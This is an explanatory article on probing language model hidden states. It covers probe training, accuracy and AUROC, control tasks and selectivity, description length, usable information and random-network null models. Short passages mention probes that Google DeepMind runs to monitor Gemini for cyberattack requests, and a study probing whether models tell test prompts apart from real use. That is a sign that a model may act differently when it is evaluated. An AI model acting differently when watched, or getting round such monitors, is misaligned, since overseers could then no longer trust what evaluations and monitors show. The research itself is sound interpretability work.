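# Probing language model hidden states for structure: what linear, nonlinear and curved-space probes can and cannot reveal

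## What is a probe, and how is one trained on a language model's hidden states?

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a chosen property of a text from the internal numbers a language model computes while processing it. The property might be whether a sentence is grammatical, where a named city lies, or whether a request is an attempt at hacking. Training the probe changes none of the language model's weights. If the probe's predictions are accurate on new texts, the numbers must carry some information about the property. The language model may have learned the structure being probed, but the probe could also have learned it from its own training labels, or the texts could contain a simpler clue that correlates with it. Much of the research on probing tries to distinguish between these explanations.

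### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. In most current models, this information comes only from earlier tokens. A feedforward step then adjusts each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

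The hidden state of a token at a given layer is the vector the model computes for that token at that layer. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. A sentence of 20 tokens produces 800 hidden states, or about 4.1 million numbers. These numbers are intermediate results in a model trained to predict text, and nobody assigned meanings to them. One can picture a hidden state as a point in a space with 5,120 axes and talk about distances and directions between hidden states, as on a map.

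### From labelled sentences to a test score

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed 25 language models, including Qwen3-14B, for grammaticality. Much of their data comes from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that differ as little as possible, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", with the grammatical sentence in each pair already labelled. Researchers can also create the labels themselves. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They labelled the originals grammatical and the copies ungrammatical. When they had a language model check 5,000 pairs, it classified 93.72% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical, so a few percent of the labels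 were probably wrong.

The next step is to run every sentence through the frozen model and save the hidden state at one layer and one token. Li and Kim use the final layer and the closing punctuation mark. The last token is a common choice because, in models whose attention only reaches backwards, only its hidden state can draw on the whole sentence. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed for the locations of places and the dates of events. They used the last token of each name, but for news headlines they got better results from a full stop added at the end. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, instead averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a text. For Qwen3-14B and one BLiMP dataset of 2,000 sentences, Li and Kim's procedure yields a table with 2,000 rows and 5,120 columns, plus a column of labels. The probe is trained on this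 table, with no further use of the language model.

When Li and Kim fit and test a probe on the same dataset, they train it on 1,600 randomly chosen sentences and test it on the other 400, repeating this 100 times with fresh random draws. They need held-out sentences because a linear probe with 5,120 weights and a constant can separate up to 5,121 points according to any labels, even random ones, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. A perfect score on the 1,600 training sentences would therefore be meaningless. Li and Kim also compare each probe with others fitted on shuffled labels, and count it as a success only if it beats them by at least five percentage points. They fitted one set of probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on all 67 BLiMP datasets. The probes succeeded on 94.0% of the datasets for Qwen3-14B and on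 13.4% for Pythia-14m, a model a thousand times smaller.

Most studies train and test a separate probe at each layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looked for a difference between test prompts and real use, fitted 480 probes, one for each of a model's 80 layers on each of six datasets. If researchers pick the best of many probes by test score, the score they report is partly luck. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues choose the layer using a separate development set.

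How probe accuracy changes across layers can also be informative. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models written descriptions of someone turning on the spot. Probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy at most layers, which is unsurprising because both are given in the text. The direction the person ends up facing, which the model would have to infer, was harder to decode. In the models trained on both images and text, probe accuracy for this final direction rose over roughly the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight.

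The best layer to probe in a language model tends to lie past the middle. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran over 54,000 probing evaluations on nine language models and found the best results at 50 to 70% of the depth. Position within the layer also matters, and choosing it together with the depth improved accuracy more than choosing either alone. Moving from the last layer's output to the output at 60% depth raised accuracy by about half a percentage point on average, while taking the vector just after a normalisation step inside that same layer raised it by 2.44 points.

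### How a probe computes its score

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

s = w·h + b

Training methods differ in how they find the weights w. The simplest method averages the hidden states of each class and subtracts one average from the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the difference-of-means direction, which Li and Kim's probes use. Here is a small example with two coordinates instead of 5,120. Suppose two grammatical sentences have the hidden states (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two ungrammatical ones have (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The class averages are (3, 2) and (0, 1), so their difference is w = (3, 1). The score, w·h + b, should be zero halfway between the averages, at (1.5, 1.5). There w·h = 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 6, so b = −6. The four sentences then score 7, 3, −3 and −7, and the straight line where the score is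 zero separates the two classes. Li and Kim first subtract an overall average from the hidden states, so they can omit b.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and searches for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With y = 1 for grammatical sentences and y = 0 for ungrammatical ones, the version that Wang and colleagues use minimises

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

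where the sum runs over the N training sentences. The first part grows when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The second part penalises large weights, and the four points above show why it has to be there. Doubling w and b leaves every point on its correct side and makes every correct label more probable, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to the same average and spread before fitting. According to *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, probe accuracy otherwise reflects the scale of the hidden states more than what a probe can decode from them.

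For a property that is a number, such as latitude or a year, Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression. They stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix A and the true values as the rows of Y, and look for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

This problem has an exact solution, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The λ term again keeps the weights small. It also guarantees that the inverse exists. Without it, AᵀA has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates.

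The usual nonlinear probe is a neural network with one hidden layer:

s = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Gurnee and Tegmark used 256 hidden units in their nonlinear probe. For hidden states of 5,120 numbers and a single output, such a probe has about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, compared with 5,121 for a linear probe. It can separate classes that no flat boundary can separate, but it can also learn much more on its own than a linear probe can.

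All of these probes predict a property from the hidden state. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues for also using an "encoding probe", which predicts the hidden state from the property, as neuroscientists do with brain recordings.

### What the test scores measure

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. Suppose we test the two-coordinate probe on four held-out sentences. The two grammatical sentences have hidden states (3, 0) and (1, 2), which score 3 and −1. The two ungrammatical ones have hidden states (1, 1) and (0, 2), which score −2 and −4. The probe mislabels the second grammatical sentence because its score is negative, so accuracy is 75%.

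AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the zero threshold. Here both grammatical sentences score higher than both ungrammatical ones, so the AUROC is 1. The probe has the right direction but a slightly misplaced threshold. Wang and colleagues use AUROC where the classes differ in size, because a probe that always gave the more common answer would then have misleadingly high accuracy.

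For numerical properties, the usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to that of always guessing the average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0 or below. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes on Meta's Llama-2-70b reached 0.911 for the locations of places around the world, but only 0.359 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

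Spearman rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If a probe predicted 1900, 1910 and 1920 for events that happened in 1800, 1850 and 2000, its rank correlation would be 1 but its R² would be about 0.08. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on only the few directions along which the hidden states vary most, rank correlation was already high while R² was lower. They concluded that the model does represent space and time, and that the probe needs its extra weights to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

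### From thermometers to misuse monitors

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. The name came a year later, when Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They probed image classifiers, including ResNet-50, where a linear probe's error fell almost continuously from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last layer probed. Linguists and computer scientists adopted the method for translation systems and sentence vectors, and from 2019 applied it mainly to BERT, a language model from Google.

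Probes are now used in commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on a middle layer of its Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on live traffic. A probe adds almost no cost because the model computes its hidden states anyway. The best probes performed about as well as a separate language model reading the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the team had to design new kinds of probes for long prompts.

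A probe used as a monitor only has to predict well, but good predictions aren't enough to show what a language model has learned. Belinkov found the literature vague about what a good probe score shows. Papers took it as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining those words.

### Five meanings of "the model represents X"

"Represents" suffers from the same vagueness. It can stand for at least five claims:

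1. X is decodable: a stated kind of probe predicts it from hidden states on examples it was not fitted to.
2. A simple probe, usually a linear one, is enough to decode X.
3. The model's training put X into the hidden states.
4. X has a particular geometric shape there, such as a line, a map or a tree.
5. The model uses X in producing its output.

A held-out score is direct evidence only of decodability, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. In an example from Klein, T is 1 when the target property is present and 0 when it is absent, N does the same for some other property, and a probe's score is T + 0.5N. Every text with the target scores at least 1 and every text without it scores at most 0.5, so the AUROC is perfect, even though the score also changes with N. Sahoo and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation. Their probe told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems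 apart with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, but each type of problem came from its own dataset, so we can't tell from the score whether the probe had detected the type of reasoning or the dataset.

A simple probe is useful because its accuracy depends on how a layer arranges information, not only on whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the input than that layer did. Linear probes still become more accurate with depth because the network rearranges the information into a form they can use more easily. A powerful enough probe could often make its predictions from the text alone, without the language model.

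Even an untrained network can arrange its hidden states in a way that helps a probe. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. To attribute a probe's result to the network's training, researchers therefore need to compare it with the result from a null model, such as the same network with random weights.

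Claims about the shape of a representation need to be tested separately from whether a probe can decode it. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) could decode relations such as "above" and "left" almost perfectly from a small Llama model. They then tested whether the vectors for "above" and "left" add up to the vector for "diagonally above and left". Over four such combinations, the sum and the actual vector were on average 67 degrees apart in the full space and 6 degrees apart after a projection onto three dimensions. The smaller angle is limited evidence, because three dimensions chosen to fit a handful of relations leave little room for the vectors to differ. Gurnee and Tegmark raise a related worry about their own maps. If a model stored only which country each place is in, a probe could learn each country's latitude from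 its training labels and produce a passable world map, even though the model had none. When they left whole countries out of the training data, the probe placed them less accurately but still far better than chance, which they consider weak evidence that the model does contain a map.

A probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) regards an internal state as representing a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A probe tests the first condition. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A chemist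 could decode that information from the paper, but people finding their way with the map don't use it. To find out whether a language model uses what a probe decodes, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes to match.

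## Was the structure in the hidden states, or did the probe learn it?

A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can generally fit even random labels, and many probing experiments use such probes. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe with 5,376 inputs, 2,625 training examples and arbitrary labels, and warns that such probes can overfit substantially. Too little data can also hide information that is there. In another round of the experiment, the probe's score on a control measure rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then 852. If the researchers had stopped at 218, they might have concluded that there was little to find.

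Testing on held-out examples guards against overfitting, but these examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share its quirks. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on average on held-out texts from the same corpora, but by only 0.043 on texts from other corpora. The study attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on clues such as topic and language, which happened to vary with the grades.

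A good held-out score therefore shows that some regularity links the hidden states to the labels, but not how much of the score depends on what the probe itself learned. Most attempts to measure this give the same probe a task it should do badly on, such as predicting meaningless labels or using hidden states from an untrained network, and compare the scores.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The probe used hidden states from ELMo, a language model that slightly predates BERT. To measure how much a probe could learn by itself, they invented a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, in both the training and test sentences.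 For example, "ran" might be tagged as an adjective every time. They drew the random tags in the same proportions as the real ones so that guessing would be about equally hard.

It matters that each word has one tag. If every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing a probe learned would carry over to new sentences, and every probe would do equally badly. With one tag per word, a probe can do well on new sentences by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the gap between the two scores:

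selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the meaningless ones. A probe that can memorise arbitrary tags for most of the vocabulary could also memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is little evidence that ELMo has anything like a noun category. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way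 to restrain probes, but it didn't improve selectivity, which went from 4.5 to 4.1.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe built this category itself by combining one clue that the word was plural with another that it was a name.

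A harder task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control rule for this task attached every occurrence of a given word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their hidden states through a matrix, was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might prefer the nonlinear probe here, because the simpler probe seems to miss some information about syntax.

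A probe's accuracy on a control task depends partly on the hidden states. No language model could know the random tags, so only the probe can learn them, but it still has to recognise each word from its hidden state, and some hidden states make that easier than others. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, apparently because word identity is harder to read from the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method tested, but another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that control accuracy can't be attributed to the probe alone.

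In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising probes for memorising. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves memorising a lot, most obviously words. They also point out that a word's real tag can depend on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its control tag is the same in every context.

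Researchers still use selectivity, but sometimes infer too much from it. A highly selective probe may be detecting something other than its target property. Sahoo and colleagues' probe for types of reasoning, for example, could have been detecting which dataset each problem came from. Either way, it would fail on random labels and so look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

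### Hidden states contain no more information than the text

Pimentel and colleagues think that the choice between "the hidden states encode it" and "the probe learned it" is a false one. They start from the standard definition of information. The entropy of a label T,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

is the average number of bits it takes to specify the label. H(T | R) is the average number of bits still needed by someone who knows the hidden state R. The mutual information between them is the difference:

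I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly for real hidden states, but a probe gives an upper limit. If the probe assigns probability q(t | r) to the correct label, its average surprise, −log₂ q(t | r), can't be lower than H(T | R) over the whole distribution. Suppose the label is noun or verb, both equally common, so that H(T) is 1 bit. If a probe's average surprise is 0.2 bits, the hidden states carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. A probe with lower average surprise would raise that figure. To measure information, researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train, however complicated, because a simpler one can underestimate how much the hidden states carry.

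The next step in their argument is more damaging. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that no computation on S can increase what S tells us about T: I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). Now let S be a sentence and R the sequence of hidden states that a model computes from it. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two different inputs produce exactly the same hidden state, which is plausible for long vectors of real numbers if one ignores rounding. One could then in principle work backwards from R to the sentence, and the inequality holds in both directions:

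I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), and therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on training, so the same is true of an untrained network that gives every sentence different hidden states. A perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines the tags of its words, which is a fact about English and not about the model. The amount of information in the hidden states therefore doesn't show what a model has learned.

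Real probes are imperfect, and the paper's experiments show how much this matters. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information multilingual BERT's hidden states carry about parts of speech than static embeddings do. In theory the difference can't be negative, because one could recover the word from its hidden state and look up its static embedding. But the estimate was negative in six of the eleven languages, though only just in one. With limited training data, the tags were harder to extract from BERT than from the static embeddings. The probes were partly measuring ease of extraction, and Pimentel and colleagues end by urging the field to define that properly.

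### Description length

At about the same time, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed one such definition. Imagine that Alice has a list of hidden states with their labels and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe p, she could do it in

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

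bits, which is the probe's total surprise. Bob doesn't have the probe, though, so the message has to make up for that as well. The total is the description length. It is short when the probe predicts well and is also cheap to communicate.

Their "online" code never sends the probe at all. Alice sends the first t₁ labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, she compresses the block after that, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the length is

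L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Take 100 labels with two possible values, sent in blocks ending at 10, 50 and 100. The first ten cost 10 bits. Suppose that one model's hidden states are so well organised that ten examples are enough for the probe to give each correct label a probability of 0.9. The other 90 labels then cost 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 24 bits. With a second model, the probe gives correct labels a probability of only 0.6 after ten examples and reaches 0.9 after fifty. The total is now about 47 bits. The probes end up equally good, but the second one had to learn more for itself.

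The "variational" code does send the probe, and charges for its weights:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution that training produces. The KL divergence between them is the number of bits needed to send the weights. A weight that can be imprecise without harming the predictions takes few bits to send.

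Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy looks similar for real tags and control tags, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the control tags. Sending the tags uncompressed would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word vectors that ELMo starts from, accuracy was higher for the control tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but their code was still much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each of the probe's hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

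Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On the starting word vectors, accuracy favoured the control task in eight of ten probe designs, while description length favoured the real task in all ten. The variational and online codes agreed in these experiments, although this is not guaranteed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes were often far longer than online ones. The online code is also easier to add to an existing experiment.

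This is a good answer to the argument that every network contains the same information, because extracting that information can take much more work from one network than from another. The result depends on the design of the probe and on the blocks or the distribution α, so a figure in kilobits is only useful when compared with another computed in the same way. A short code also doesn't show that the probe found the intended property, since labels that coincide with datasets, like those of Sahoo and colleagues, would compress well too.

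### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself, so that it depends on who is trying to use it. Let V be the set of predictors that an observer is able to use, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y, for that observer, is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve:

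H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the observer gets to see X instead of nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of Y. The R² scores that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for latitude and longitude were therefore, in effect, estimates of usable information.

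Under this definition, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, though a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. A network's layers can do something similar to decryption. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" when they match. No linear probe gets a lower average log loss than guessing 50/50, so if V is the set of linear probes, the usable information is 0. If the next layer adds a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, a linear probe can read the label from it. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

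This fits Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes improve with depth. Usable information also depends on the choice of probe, so a researcher who reports it has to specify V, and a figure for linear probes doesn't contradict a different figure for neural networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses the framework to compare what different representations make available to later stages of computation.

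*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to what a hidden state R adds to a baseline B that the researcher already has:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In practice, one trains a probe on the baseline and the hidden state together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. This improves on training one probe on the hidden state alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtracting the baseline score. If the hidden state and the baseline each provide half a bit about the label, that subtraction gives zero even when the information doesn't overlap. When it doesn't overlap, the conditional version gives half a bit, as long as V contains a predictor that can combine the two.

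### Networks with random weights

None of these measures establishes whether training is responsible for what a probe finds, so researchers run the same analysis on a null model. Hewitt and Liang used a version of ELMo with untrained layers above the starting word vectors. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from its hidden states, compared with 96.6% from the second layer of the trained model. Voita and Titov's random ELMo gave 95.7%, compared with 97.8% for the trained first layer. The starting word vectors alone gave 91.3%, so the random layers had helped. Even with random weights, a layer mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can learn to use the information about those neighbours. Selectivity and code length did separate trained from untrained networks. Selectivity was 20.6 for Hewitt and Liang's untrained network and 31.4 for the trained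 layer, while Voita and Titov's online code took 294 kilobits with random weights and 192 with trained ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tests like these should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using analysis methods of the time, they tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

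The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the hidden states of each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations are luck, since about one in twenty tests will pass that threshold when there is no real relationship, and the paper notes that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. But a probe can succeed without luck, because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which vectors go with good reviews.

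To test for this, the paper proposes training the same probe on B randomised copies of the network. If T_obs is the score on the real network and T_b the score on copy b, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of copies. With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 copies.

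The paper applied this test, with 100 random copies, to three standard probing tasks:

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of places.** This was a repeat of one of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on a small model, Pythia-160m. Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

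BERT's other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of that information is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers. The test isolates what the trained layers add, and for the sentiment task that was too little to detect.

Some properties do disappear in a random network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to tell true from false statements about animals. On Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, little or no better than guessing. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. Individual words are presumably little help, because the same words can occur in true and false statements. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for properties in small groups of a hidden state's coordinates and got an intermediate result. Random versions of three recent models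 scored between 0.60 and 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. The paper attributes what the probes still found in the random versions to similarities between the input vectors that pass through the random layers.

### Why beating a random network is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

1. **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or on running many tests without correcting for it.
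2. **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for something that the network stores nonlinearly.
3. **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
4. **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, a researcher shows that a property is linearly decodable and concludes that the network computes it.

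The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatched claim. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models can expose many mismatched claims. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and null models do little about it. If a probe does better on a trained model than on random networks, that rules out the explanation that any network with the same architecture would give the same result, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right. For example, if the trained model represents a text's topic, and topic correlates with the label, a probe that reads the topic will do better on the trained model than on any random copy.

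The paper recommends restricting the kinds of probe allowed and, when several explanations fit, reporting all of them. It also suggests nulls that test narrower claims, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a checkpoint from early in training. The null has to suit the claim. Randomly rotating the hidden states, which the paper also suggests, would test a claim about individual coordinates. It would be useless for a claim about linear decodability, because a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights would score exactly the same after the rotation.

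### When shuffled labels are too weak a test

The simplest null baseline is to keep the trained network and shuffle the labels, as Li and Kim did for grammaticality. This is a fair test of whether a score could be due to chance, but it can be far too easy to pass.

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) probes physics-informed neural networks, which are not language models. Such a network takes a position and a time as input, outputs a quantity such as temperature, and is trained to make that output satisfy a given equation. The paper probes the networks' hidden states at points on a grid for physical quantities, including the slope and curvature of the solution. For every quantity, the result was more than five standard deviations above the average for shuffled versions.

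This is because physical quantities vary smoothly. Neighbouring points have similar temperatures, and they also have similar hidden states, because the network is a smooth function of position and time. A probe can therefore predict almost any smooth quantity fairly well from the hidden states of almost any such network. Shuffling the values across the grid destroys the smoothness, so the probe predicts the real values better than the shuffled ones whether or not the network has learned any physics.

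Patil and colleagues instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as null networks. A quantity passed only if the probe scored higher on the trained network than on 95% of the null networks. This time linear probes passed for 16 of 25 quantities. For the heat equation, probes reached an R² near 1 on every network, trained or not. Results were more informative for sharp features. For the Burgers equation, which describes a forming shock wave, the R² for the steepness of the solution was 0.850, against 0.425 at the 95th percentile of the null networks. The researchers then wrote down predictions for three new equations before training networks on them. For one of these equations, the probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.991, against 0.149 for the null networks.

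When a trained network fails to beat the null networks, the result is harder to interpret. The network for the heat equation solved it to within 0.1%, yet only one of its three quantities passed. When every network scores near 1, training cannot make a visible difference.

Text isn't smooth in the same way, but it has plenty of structure that shuffling destroys. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a 70-billion-parameter language model to predict which prompts would derail its responses. From layer 16 onward, the probe beat all 200 shuffled versions. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses. That probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 in the later layers of the large model. Prompts that derailed the large model tended to be ambiguous, and the small model could represent ambiguity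 too. Only the remaining 14 points or so could reflect something particular to the large model, and according to the study, part of that difference may come from the large model representing the prompts in more detail.

Shuffling labels is a stricter control when the shuffle preserves more of the data's structure. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success on a task. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls, so position alone can't explain their performance. Their average lead in AUROC was 0.284 on a Llama model with 8 billion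 parameters and 0.263 on a slightly smaller Qwen model.

### What each check excludes

Recent studies often combine several checks. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses shuffled labels, a probe that sees only which tokens are in the prompt, and a probe trained on a table of random numbers the same size as the table of hidden states. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a random projection, which compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers. This measures how well the probe still works after compression, but it doesn't rule out a rival explanation as the other checks do. Description length and usable information don't either. They measure how easily a probe can extract a property, and they need a comparison before they count as evidence.

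| Check | What a clear win for the real probe excludes | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | The probe only memorised its training examples | A clue in the data that goes with the label |
| Random numbers in place of hidden states | The size of the probe is enough by itself | Anything the hidden states carry over from the text |
| Shuffled labels | Luck, or the proportions of the classes | Any regular link between text and label |
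| Labels shuffled within groups, such as positions | The probe only detected the group | A clue that varies inside the groups |
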